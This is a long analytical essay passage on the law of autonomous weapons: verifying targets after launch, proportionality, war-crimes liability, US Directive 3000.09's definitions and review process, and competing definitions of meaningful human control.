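Nobody can tell from the munition alone whether it meets any of these standards. The invented munition described earlier produces 0.1 wrong matches on average when it searches 50 square kilometres. With ten tanks there, about one match in ninety is wrong. But if there is only a one in twenty chance that a single tank is there, the search produces 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 correct matches on average, and about 69 per cent of matches are wrong. The munition may register an equally good match in both cases, so what the crew knows about the area is part of the verification.

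### A chosen truck and an unknown one

A crew that has chosen a particular truck can verify it before launch by watching it, checking their sources, deciding that it is a military objective and confirming that the seeker has locked on to it. The duty to verify continues until the attack. Sari notes that Norway's manual requires soldiers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him. Applied to vehicles, this rule would cover a drone that loses sight of an army truck behind a barn. If the drone has lost its link to the crew, only its software can identify the truck again.

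When the crew has chosen only a category of target, there is no particular object to check at launch. Rocket launchers are military objectives, but as Sari points out in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), that does not show that a detected object is a launcher and not an ice-cream van. A commander cannot solve the problem by declaring a whole valley a battlefield. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal looked at who had been targeted in each incident and refused to judge attacks by the character of the zones where they took place.

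### The Red Cross: settle it before activation

The ICRC holds that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it. People must judge whether an attack is lawful, and activation is their last chance to do so. Users must therefore be satisfied then that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. The ICRC finds a precedent in the rules on mines, which apply when soldiers lay a mine, not only when it explodes.

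On this reading, sending a munition after troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to set it off, or if the user does not know what else might set it off. The user must also understand how the sensor works. The user of a searching munition needs to know how darkness, weather and decoys affect how it matches targets, just as someone who drops a laser-guided bomb needs to know how smoke affects the laser.

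The position makes clear when someone must take responsibility, and it prevents a crew from leaving difficult cases to the weapon. It also makes many launches unlawful, since few crews can vouch for every vehicle that may enter an area over several hours. The ICRC accepts this and would limit such weapons to targets that are military by nature, among other restrictions.

### Sari: people and machine share the check

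Sari thinks the duty cannot end at activation. He treats NATO's procedure for planned attacks as a series of filters. Political leaders decide which sets of targets staff may consider, staff test the intelligence on each candidate, and the people carrying out the attack identify the object before they strike. A searching munition takes over only some of the last steps, so people and the machine share the selection.

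He divides verification in a similar way. Someone or something has to gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirm that this object is the one about to be hit, which he calls individuation. His two main examples are based on Harpy and the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael. The table also includes the missile locked on one truck for comparison.

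| Part of verification | Missile locked on one truck | Harpy searching an area | SPICE-250 as Sari imagines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The crew | People store radar signals; Harpy listens for them | People approve the profiles; the bomb's camera searches |
| Assessing reliability | The crew | People set how close a match must be; Harpy applies the limit | People set the limit; the bomb applies it to learned features |
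| Legal characterisation | The crew, for this truck | People, for a category | People, for several categories |
| Individuation | The crew, at lock-on | Harpy | The bomb, which then tracks the object until impact |

People decide before launching Harpy that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives. Sari thinks this leaves the machine a modest share of the work, because Harpy recognises a radar by the emission that defines the category and attacks as soon as it has a match. This slightly understates the machine's share, since a signal does not identify the radar's owner. In the current war between Russia and Ukraine, for example, both sides use the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system.

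A pilot using the SPICE-250 ordinarily assigns each bomb a specific target. Sari imagines a system of this kind sent to find air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows. If it detects two guns and an air-defence vehicle, it classifies all three, ranks them by criteria people have set, picks one and tracks it until impact.

This system does more of the verification than Harpy. It recognises a gun by learned features, perhaps a long barrel on a tracked hull, but these only stand in for what makes the gun a military objective, and a crane on tracks might share them. The system must also avoid switching to another object between detection and impact. Sari thinks that if it could change its own profiles or limits, the line between applying a legal category and making a new one would blur. Rafael says the learning takes place before the strike, which at least gives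 people a chance to test the result.

In both cases, the individual target is picked out after launch because there is no individual object to pick out before then. Sari concludes that the duty to verify continues after launch and that the machine carries out part of it. He argues that if people had to make every legal determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not accept. He adds that the ICRC wants attackers to keep checking information during an attack, so far as feasible. After activation, the weapon may be the only thing able to do that.

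The ICRC has a way out of this dilemma, because people can sometimes verify every member of a group without knowing which one a weapon will hit. If officers have closed a valley to civilians and watched ten enemy tanks drive in, they may be able to say that anything matching the target profile there in the next ten minutes will be one of those tanks. The munition then determines only which tank it hits. This works when the area is small and well watched and the search is short, which is close to what the ICRC proposes.

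The ICRC and Sari mainly disagree about launches where the crew cannot vouch for everything that might match the target profile. The ICRC would forbid them. Sari would allow some, if the machine can verify targets reliably enough and no better check is feasible. He says that, other things being equal, people must verify targets where they can do it better. But he would let a machine do all the verification where the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely harm to civilians, for instance because waiting for people would destroy the military advantage.

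That exception could be abused. An army that buys munitions without data links makes human checking harder by its own choice. A commander who has both Harpys and Harops should not be able to claim that looking at the target was infeasible merely because he picked the Harpy. Sari cites a similar point by the lawyer William Boothby, that an army should send a crewed mission if it could fulfil the duty and an autonomous one could not. SIPRI treats it as an open question how far users may rely on such weapons to meet their legal obligations.

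### Proportionality without a known target

Attacking a correctly identified military objective may still be unlawful, because the proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Both the harm and the advantage depend on which object the weapon hits and when.

Suppose a search area contains twenty enemy radars, nineteen in open fields and one beside a school, where a strike would probably kill thirty children. If each radar is equally likely to transmit first, the expected number of deaths is 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5. An officer might consider that acceptable for destroying an air-defence radar, but the figure averages nineteen strikes that would kill no civilians with one that would probably kill thirty children. In this case the ICRC is right to insist on considering every possible strike, because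 an officer who looks only at the average could overlook the danger to the school. The officer should exclude the school from the search area or not launch.

Sari also thinks the assessment needs an actual target, and infers that the rule applies only once the weapon has found one. He insists that this does not excuse the people who launched it, and gives them three options. The weapon can send what it has detected to a person and wait, which takes time. It can weigh the harm on its own, although lawyers widely agree that current systems cannot do this. Or it can break off the attack whenever civilians or civilian objects are at risk, which is technically the easiest option but would mean abandoning many attacks that the law allows. A weapon that detects only radar signals could not do even this, because it cannot detect the school.

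A related rule, Article 57(3), applies when attackers can choose between military objectives that offer a similar military advantage. They must choose the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least. A munition that attacks the first usable match it finds does not make this comparison.

### When a wrong match becomes a crime

Failing to verify a target can violate the law of war without being a war crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor would have to prove a listed crime, such as intentionally directing an attack against civilians or launching an attack knowing it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm.

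Suppose an officer sends a munition after tanks, knowing there is about one chance in ten that it will hit a lorry instead, and it hits a lorry and kills the driver. Under the statute, a person generally intends a result if he means to cause it or knows that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Neither is true here. Sari notes that the court has defined directing an attack as selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack, and this officer's intended target was a tank.

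The case changes if the officer knows that the area contains a hundred civilian lorries and no tanks. If the munition checks every lorry and has an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly matching each, the chance that it matches none is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or less than 3 in 100,000. The munition will then hit a lorry in the ordinary course of events.

Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, lies between these cases. Judges at the International Criminal Court have generally held that it does not meet the statute's ordinary standard of intent. But the Protocol's list of grave breaches uses the word "wilfully", and the Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2003, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, that this includes recklessness but not mere negligence. By that standard, the officer who accepted a one-in-ten risk might be guilty, depending on how important the tanks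 were and whether he could have waited or chosen a smaller area.

He could not escape responsibility just by saying that he was aiming at tanks. The same tribunal convicted Milan Martić, a leader of the Croatian Serbs, over rocket attacks on Zagreb in 1995. The defence pointed to military targets in the city, but the rockets could not hit a specific target from the distance at which they were fired, and the judges found that he had wilfully attacked civilians. An officer who knows that a munition cannot tell tanks from lorries, and sends it to a road full of lorries, is in a similar position.

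Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander can be guilty of crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. It would apply to a general who learns that his crews are deliberately sending munitions into crowded towns and does nothing. The doctrine does not make the munition his subordinate, because it requires somebody to commit a crime, and a munition cannot. If the crew launched carelessly but without criminal intent, there may be no international crime for the general to answer for, although national military law may punish carelessness. This legal gap can exist even when everyone agrees who was at fault, unlike the moral gap in Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers.

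### Has the machine made a legal judgement?

When Harpy matches a signal and dives, it completes a check that Article 57 requires, but it does so by applying a judgement that people have already made about enemy radars. A breath-testing machine works in a similar way. Its reading may decide the case against a driver, but legislators set the alcohol limit, and the machine only measures whether the driver is over it.

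The comparison fails for legal rules that nobody has reduced to a measurement. The ICRC points out that states disagree on what a white flag means. The United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender. Engineers could program a munition to spare anyone with a white cloth, and this might save many lives. But neither the munition nor any person would have judged whether a particular soldier was surrendering.

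The law also presumes, in case of doubt, that an object normally used by civilians is civilian. Sari argues that a machine gives effect to this presumption if it holds its fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. This produces the result the presumption requires, but the machine is comparing its confidence with a number. The people who chose that number decided how much doubt was acceptable, perhaps for roads they had never seen.

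Sari argues that the quality of the check matters, whoever or whatever performs it. For a farmer on the road, that quality matters most, but a court also has to consider what the attacker believed. In the appeal of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, the judges asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the object was in military use. After a wrong match, a court would have to ask whether the officer who launched the munition could reasonably have believed this, given the test results he had read, the area he had set and when anyone had last seen what was in it.

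## United States Directive 3000.09

Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, officials must classify a weapon before it is built, according to whether a person or the weapon itself will select the targets. Most weapons that select their own targets need approval from senior officials.

The policy dates from 2012, and its latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, said that one aim of the update was to clarify the language so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand it the same way (Breaking Defense, *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*, 2023). *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the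 core of the policy did not change.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so the deadline was 3 September. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early October 2026, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy.

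### Two definitions that overlap

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets ...". The weapon is autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It can still find and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time its shots and home in, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets it attacks.

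A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla, rather than a general class or type of target. An officer therefore selects a specific target group by ordering an attack on the ten tanks that have just driven into a valley, but not by ordering an attack on any tank of a certain model.

Some weapons meet the directive's definitions of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. CNAS (2021) describes a munition that releases smaller ones over a chosen group of targets and leaves each to pick its own. The glossary defines target selection as identifying "an individual target or a specific group of targets" for engagement, so the weapon seems autonomous because the smaller munitions select individual targets. But it is also semi-autonomous, because an operator selected the group. The semi-autonomous classification has to prevail,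 or there would be little point in allowing operators to select groups.

The definitions also differ because the first concerns what a weapon can do, while the second concerns what people intend it to do. A missile that searches for its target after launch can always hit something that nobody chose, so its classification depends heavily on intention.

### The condition on fire-and-forget munitions

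The directive counts fire-and-forget munitions, and homing munitions that lock on after launch, as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics, techniques and procedures to maximise the probability that the only targets in the seeker's "acquisition basket" when it switches on are those an operator has selected. The acquisition basket is the space in which the seeker can detect an object and lock on to it. Diplomats in Geneva have negotiated a similar exception.

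Some invented numbers show what the condition requires. Suppose a crew fires at a military convoy on a road where there is, on average, one civilian lorry every four kilometres, spaced at random. If the seeker's basket covers two kilometres of the road, it will contain half a lorry on average, and the chance that it contains none is

e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61.

If a fresher report of the convoy's position lets the crew shrink the basket to half a kilometre, the chance rises to e^(−0.125), or about 0.88. A crew that doesn't wait for the report when it easily could has failed to maximise the probability. But if no report was coming, 0.61 may have been the best the crew could do, and the directive sets no minimum. The missile could then count as semi-autonomous despite a substantial risk that a lorry was in view. That classification doesn't settle whether the launch was lawful, because the duty to verify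 the target applies to both classes of weapon.

The condition also refers only to the moment when the seeker switches on. This is reasonable for a missile that homes for ten seconds, but when a munition keeps its seeker on for two hours, what was in view at the start is a poor guide to what it may hit at the end.

### Four uses, classified

If a crew locks a missile on to one truck and fires, this use is semi-autonomous under the directive, because an operator has identified the target and the missile only has to home in on it.

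Now suppose the crew fires the same missile at a convoy behind a ridge. If a scout has reported six army trucks on a certain road and an operator has chosen to attack them, the operator has selected a specific group without seeing it. Because the missile locks on after launch, the classification also depends on the crew's procedures. If they make it as likely as possible that only those six trucks will be in the seeker's basket, the use is semi-autonomous, whichever truck the missile hits. But if the crew has heard only that the army often uses the road, and fires in the hope of finding trucks there, the use is autonomous because the crew has selected only a type of target.

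An anti-radar munition such as Harpy, sent to circle over an area, is autonomous under the directive because "any radar transmitting on these frequencies" describes a class of targets rather than specific targets chosen by an operator. If an operator could watch and call off the attack, the munition would still be autonomous, but in the category of "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system". It would be semi-autonomous if an operator had to choose each radar before it could attack. The munition is harder to classify if staff officers have located all four enemy radars in the area and want to destroy any one of them. They have arguably selected a group, but they would need procedures to make it unlikely that the munition would find a fifth radar, which is difficult over a flight of several hours.

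The drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked is semi-autonomous because its software provides terminal guidance to a selected target. If it loses the truck behind a barn and searches again, it remains semi-autonomous as long as its developers and pilot intend it to attack only that truck. If it misidentifies a farmer's truck as the marked one and strikes it, the directive classes the strike as an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against something commanders or operators did not mean to target. A drone designed to attack any army truck after losing the first would have an autonomous mode and would normally need senior review, even if pilots rarely used that mode.

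The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser-guided and wire-guided ones. It also excludes mines, unguided munitions and cyber capabilities.

### Who has to approve the weapon

Most autonomous weapons need approval twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces put them into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, review the weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

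At the first review, officials must verify, among other things, that the design lets people exercise enough judgment, that it accounts for risks to non-targets, and that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its operators intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must break off or get more input from an operator. The second review also covers training, test results, and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly after an unexpected failure. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

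Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, with the same limit to equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

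A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision fits the second exemption. The same gun would not fit it if someone set it to target the crews of attacking boats, because the exemption does not cover human targets.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The separate requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment still apply, but the senior officials outside the programme no longer check that they are met. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the waiver and objected that the directive leaves it unclear who decides when a weapon needs review. It noted that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the review.

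The directive partly answers the objection about who decides. The department's acquisition rules must require a written record of why a weapon is exempt, and a working group can advise a military service that asks for help. But the service that wants the weapon seems to make the first decision about whether it is exempt, and it also decides whether to ask for advice. Outsiders cannot easily check the result. When campaigners asked in January 2023 how the Pentagon had used the policy, officials said they could not comment on specific weapons, Breaking Defense reported.

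As Lawfare explains, the directive neither prohibits nor permits any particular type of weapon, and only determines when a weapon needs extra scrutiny. Many people, including some officers, have mistaken it for a ban. An American colonel said in 2021 that policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong", and the 2023 text does not contain that requirement either.

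The Pentagon's public assurances are therefore stronger than its written policy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the American military revised in April 2026. In it, the military foresees systems in which AI starts an action while a human monitors it. Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may accurately describe current practice, but the directive would allow the department to change the practice after a review.

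### Why "judgment" and not "control"

The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, objects that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version makes clear what level is appropriate.

In a 2018 working paper for the GGE, the United States defended the flexible wording, arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation, and that a computer may perform some functions better than a person. It also defended the word "judgment", arguing that control is the wrong thing to measure. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a machine recommends a strike may have complete control over the weapon but exercise hardly any judgment. An automated weapon may also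 carry out a careful decision more accurately than a person steering by hand.

The 2025 American paper that Sari quotes fits this approach, because it describes the operator as anticipating what the missile will lock on to. This is a judgment the operator can make well or badly, even if nobody can redirect the missile afterwards. The directive likewise calls for judgment in planning an attack as well as in carrying it out.

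The argument about the button is a good one. A crew that has watched ten tanks enter an empty valley may know far more about what its munition will hit than a pilot steering a drone towards a blur on a small screen. But the crew's judgment can go out of date after launch. If a school bus stops beside the convoy, the crew may correctly judge that the attack should stop and have no way to stop it. The rule about time and area keeps the weapon within its original instructions, but the crew can change those instructions only if it still has some control over the weapon.

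The 2026 memorandum already requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. The updated directive must be consistent with this requirement. If officials apply it to each munition, a munition that uses AI to recognise its target and has no data link would fail it in flight. They might instead apply it to the whole programme and count a correction to the next batch as compliance.

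### How far "selected by an operator" can stretch

The directive excludes types of target, so an officer can't claim to have "selected" every tank the enemy owns. But it doesn't say how large a discrete group may be, how widely its members may be spread, or how recently anyone must have seen them. An officer might select a battalion of 30 tanks, last seen yesterday and now somewhere within 40 square kilometres. Because the battalion is a particular formation, a munition sent after it could be classed as semi-autonomous, even though in flight it would do the same thing as a munition sent to attack any tank in that area.

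The directive's defenders can cite its condition on homing munitions, which would require the officer to rely on procedures that maximize the chance that only the battalion's tanks are in view. That is hard to do with a day-old report and such a large area. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, and Horowitz also argue that choosing a group of targets keeps a person in the loop, but this is less convincing when the officer knows little more about the targets than their battalion's name and an old location.

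Defenders can also argue that a wrong classification does limited harm because testing, legal review and the requirement of human judgment apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. But if a service interprets "target group" too broadly to avoid the senior review, the officials best placed to notice this will not review the weapon.

The definitions may also matter outside the Pentagon. Arms Control Today reports that in early 2026 the department took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. If a contract with such a safeguard adopted the directive's categories, the safeguard could fail to cover a missile fired at an unseen convoy simply because an operator had selected the convoy.

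*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. A modest update could address much of the problem by requiring a recent observation of any group an operator selects and limiting the area and time in which a munition may search for it. The Pentagon might resist fixed numbers, since a ten-minute limit that is short for the open ocean would be long for a busy road. It could still require each weapon's approval documents to state limits for the places where crews will use it.

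## Meaningful human control, from campaign phrase to definition

Meaningful human control is the standard that people must keep more than nominal control over each attack. The British organisation Article 36, named after the article of Additional Protocol I on reviewing new weapons, proposed it in April 2013, and campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons soon adopted it. Article 36 added "meaningful" with an unthinking operator in mind, and the United States cites the same kind of operator to explain why it prefers "judgment" to "control".

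### The operator who only presses a button

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, told parliament that weapon systems would "always be under human control". His ministry's doctrine was less clear. In a 2011 note, the ministry imagined an uncrewed aircraft that patrols an area, looks for a type of target and reports what it finds. The ministry called it "only a small technical step" from there to an aircraft that fires based on data from its own sensors. It thought this would be lawful if the aircraft's control system properly applied the law of war.

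Article 36 replied in *Killer Robots*, a policy paper with the same main title as Sparrow's article. It pointed out that people would set some limits on a mission even if the weapon were fully autonomous. Lord Astor could therefore keep his promise while the armed forces left every choice of target to machines.

In a later paper, Article 36 (2016) derived the phrase from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, doesn't have control in any substantial sense. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe someone who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on, with no idea what any shot will hit.

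The phrase spread quickly. It was a major theme of the first CCW talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014, and a 2015 open letter from AI researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Denmark said all use of force must remain under meaningful human control. Croatia said a ban on weapons without such control should not be unthinkable.

People could agree on the phrase without agreeing on how much control was enough. Article 36 accepted that "appropriate", "sufficient" or "necessary" would leave the same question open. It preferred "meaningful" partly because the word suggests something human, whereas the others could describe an administrative procedure.

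### Four definitions compared

Article 36's first definition had three parts: information, action and accountability. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) added requirements for the technology and for what people can do after launch. Horowitz and Scharre started from how armed forces already use weapons. The ICRC (2021) proposed limits on target types, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which forces may use the weapons.

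| Element | Article 36, 2013 | Roff and Moyes | Horowitz and Scharre | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technology | No separate requirement | Predictable, reliable and transparent | Designed and tested for effective control, with trained operators | No unpredictable weapons |
| What people must know | The target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and why an object is a target | The outcome sought, the technology and the context | Enough to ensure that their action is lawful | Enough to judge every possible strike before activation |
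| What people must do | Start the attack by a positive action | Act while their information is still relevant | Make an informed, conscious decision | Keep to the limits on targets and situations |
| After launch | No separate requirement | A potential for timely intervention | No general need to be able to recall the weapon | Limits on time, area and scale |
| Who answers | Those who assess the information and carry out the attack | The person who acts, and the organisations behind the system | Each person for their own decisions | Those who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack |

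Roff and Moyes allow intervention by "another system, process, or human", and say that "timely" might mean picoseconds, which is too fast for any person to act. An automatic cut-off may make a weapon much safer, but the human control comes from whoever decided beforehand when the cut-off should operate, as a Brimstone crew does by setting the point where the missile destroys itself.

The ICRC's limits are easier to check than an operator's state of mind. An inspector can find out whether an army's rules restrict a munition to ten minutes, but may never learn what the operator understood when launching it. A short time limit reduces the chance of a wrong match and, as Article 36 points out, leaves less time for the commander's intentions to change. Limits on area have to suit the surroundings, since a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land. The limits don't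 guarantee control, however, because an operator could comply with a ten-minute limit while sending a munition to a busy road they know nothing about.

Article 36 also insists on control over "individual attacks". One attack may include several targets, so a crew could send ten munitions after ten tanks in a valley as a single attack. But suppose a general also calls it a single attack when he sends fifty munitions to destroy every tank in a province over a week. One decision would then cover strikes in villages he has never heard of. Article 36 fears that autonomous weapons will stretch the legal meaning of "attack" until the human judgement the law requires becomes almost meaningless. Roff and Moyes therefore require control at the tactical level, where commanders deal with particular attacks, and do not accept a general's approval of the whole campaign as a substitute. They admit that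 nobody has settled how far apart the targets of one attack may be, or how long it may last.

Roff and Moyes also want operators to understand a weapon's goals and subgoals, and to be able to adjust those goals when their own intentions change. They use the word "goals" without treating the weapon as an agent. Article 36 similarly holds that a machine programmed to attack the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle is carrying out a process that its commander should have anticipated, rather than applying the law.

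### Tracking and tracing

Most of these definitions list things that help people keep control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to define control itself. They adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. Responsibility depends on whether the process behind a decision responds to reasons and is the person's own.

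An agoraphobic man may see someone in the street who needs help, know that he should go out, and be unable to. His decision does not respond to the reason he recognises. A woman who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on the coin, so she cannot blame it for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea of a decision process to include the machines and organisations through which people act. They replace the two requirements with the conditions of tracking and tracing, and hold that meaningful human control requires both.

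*Tracking* comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose some viewers leave a Wimbledon final when Federer is about to win. While they are away, it starts to rain, and the broadcaster switches to last year's final, which he also won. The viewers come back, watch him serve for the match and win, and switch off. Play then resumes, and he wins this year's final too. The viewers had good grounds for believing that he won, and their belief is true, but they would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

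A weapon's sensor can be right by luck in the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of children at a target. The system tracks their presence only if

- it would register children if they were there, and
- it would not register children if they were not there.

They give the example of a program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, so it would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf. A drone trained on pictures of muddy roads might rely on mud in the same way. They accept that no system passes in every imaginable situation and that people must set a reasonable threshold.

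The condition requires the system to track both the facts and the moral reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour changes when those reasons change. These people need not include the operator. If an army's lawyers have a drone programmed to stay away from hospitals, it may track their reasons even when it stops its pilot from flying it to one.

*Tracing* concerns the people behind the system. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving properly at the moment of a crash, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink when he knew he would drive. For a weapon, at least one person involved in its design or use must be in a position to understand

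- what the system can do and what effects it may have, and
- that others may justly blame them for those effects.

The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose a munition's programmers know that it confuses ambulances with army trucks, but think only the commander is responsible for its use. The commander accepts responsibility but believes that it recognises ambulances perfectly. The munition is outside meaningful human control, though nobody intends to misuse it, because no one has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. A general who signs a "blank check" for a weapon he doesn't understand would also fail the test.

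### A bus arrives after launch

Suppose a crew locks a missile onto an army truck 20 seconds' flight away. Five seconds after launch, a school bus stops beside the truck. The crew now has a strong reason to stop the attack, but nobody can call the missile back and its seeker follows only the truck. The missile would strike whether or not the bus was there, so it does not track this reason.

The crew may have dealt with the problem before launch. If they could see that the nearest bus was five kilometres away and travelling at 20 metres a second, they would know it could cover only 400 metres before impact. The missile would then not need to respond to buses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this kind of control. In their example, a self-driving car cannot safely deal with cyclists, but planners can keep it under control by giving it a separate lane. Whether the missile tracks the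 crew's reasons well enough therefore depends partly on the traffic near its target.

The tracing condition is easier to satisfy here because the crew chose the truck, knows it can't recall the missile and expects to answer for the strike. If a bus arrives unexpectedly, we may know whom to question even though the attack failed the tracking condition.

Now suppose a munition searches a province for army trucks for six hours. It responds to the shape of a vehicle, but not to families in the back, soldiers who have surrendered or a ceasefire that begins in the third hour. The crew cannot rule these out by looking at the road before launch, because a bus travelling at 20 metres a second covers more than 430 kilometres in six hours. The munition could respond to many of these reasons not to strike if an operator inspected each target, and to some extent if it searched a closed valley for a much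 shorter time.

The tracing condition is also harder to satisfy, because the people who understand the munition may not be the ones who know the province. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy might take over its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will manage all this just because a procedure requires it. Their doubt is a good reason to test commanders' understanding, but it doesn't prove that well-trained commanders would fail.

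On their account, a weapon unable to comply with the law may still be under meaningful human control if its commander knows this and uses it anyway for military advantage. Suppose two officers fire identical missiles and a bus stops beside each target. One officer desperately wants to stop the attack, while the other does not care about the passengers. Only the second officer's missile is doing what its user wants, so the account has the awkward consequence that the callous officer seems to have more control.

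Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can serve bad ends. The callous officer is plainly guilty, and an account of guilt should reflect that. But a rule about weapons can't depend on how heartless their users are. Their account can avoid this dependence by specifying whose reasons are relevant, a question they leave open to moral disagreement. For a weapons treaty, the obvious choice is the reasons that IHL requires attackers to consider. Neither missile would then track the reason to spare the bus.

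### Stones and shells

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars and campaigners, proposed a stricter standard, under which a commander would need full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre object that even a thrown rock can't be called back. They argue that most weapons in history would have lacked meaningful human control by this standard, so it could not show what is new about autonomous weapons. They consider fire-and-forget missiles to be under effective control because trained operators know how the missiles behave and know their limits.

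This objection to the 2014 standard is convincing, but it is much weaker against Article 36, which says that a capacity to intervene may be necessary for systems that operate over a longer period. The gunners' information is usually still good when a shell lands 40 seconds after firing, but it may be worthless after six hours. Horowitz and Scharre themselves point out the new danger that a faulty autonomous weapon might attack many wrong targets.

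### Is the phrase too vague?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" might become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* observes that despite the support the phrase has attracted, nobody knows what it means in practice.

Article 36 answered that it had always offered the phrase as a way to organise the debate, and that any other adjective would need defining too. That was fair in the early years, when governments had barely begun to discuss the subject, but it would be little help to an officer who needed to know whether a six-hour search was allowed.

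Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) doubt that one detailed rule on human control could suit both a weapon that picks targets among civilians and a system that shoots down incoming rockets. A milder form of control might be enough for the second. Under the law on proportionality, no treaty says how many civilian deaths are "excessive", but attackers still have to make that judgement and courts can review it. Meaningful human control could work similarly if a treaty combined this general standard with specific requirements for particular uses.

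### Learning from air defence

Horowitz and Scharre think no practical definition should exclude weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. Their example is the automatic defences that at least 30 countries use to protect ships, vehicles and bases. People switch these systems on, supervise them and can switch them off, but need not approve each shot.

Bode and Watts, in *Meaning-less human control* (2021), give a reason not to base a definition of meaningful human control on existing practice. Before their work on loitering munitions, they catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems and studied well-known failures. In a summary (2021), Bode concludes that decades of developing, testing and using such systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control in particular situations. If so, a definition written to fit those systems would make the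 reduced level of control the official standard.

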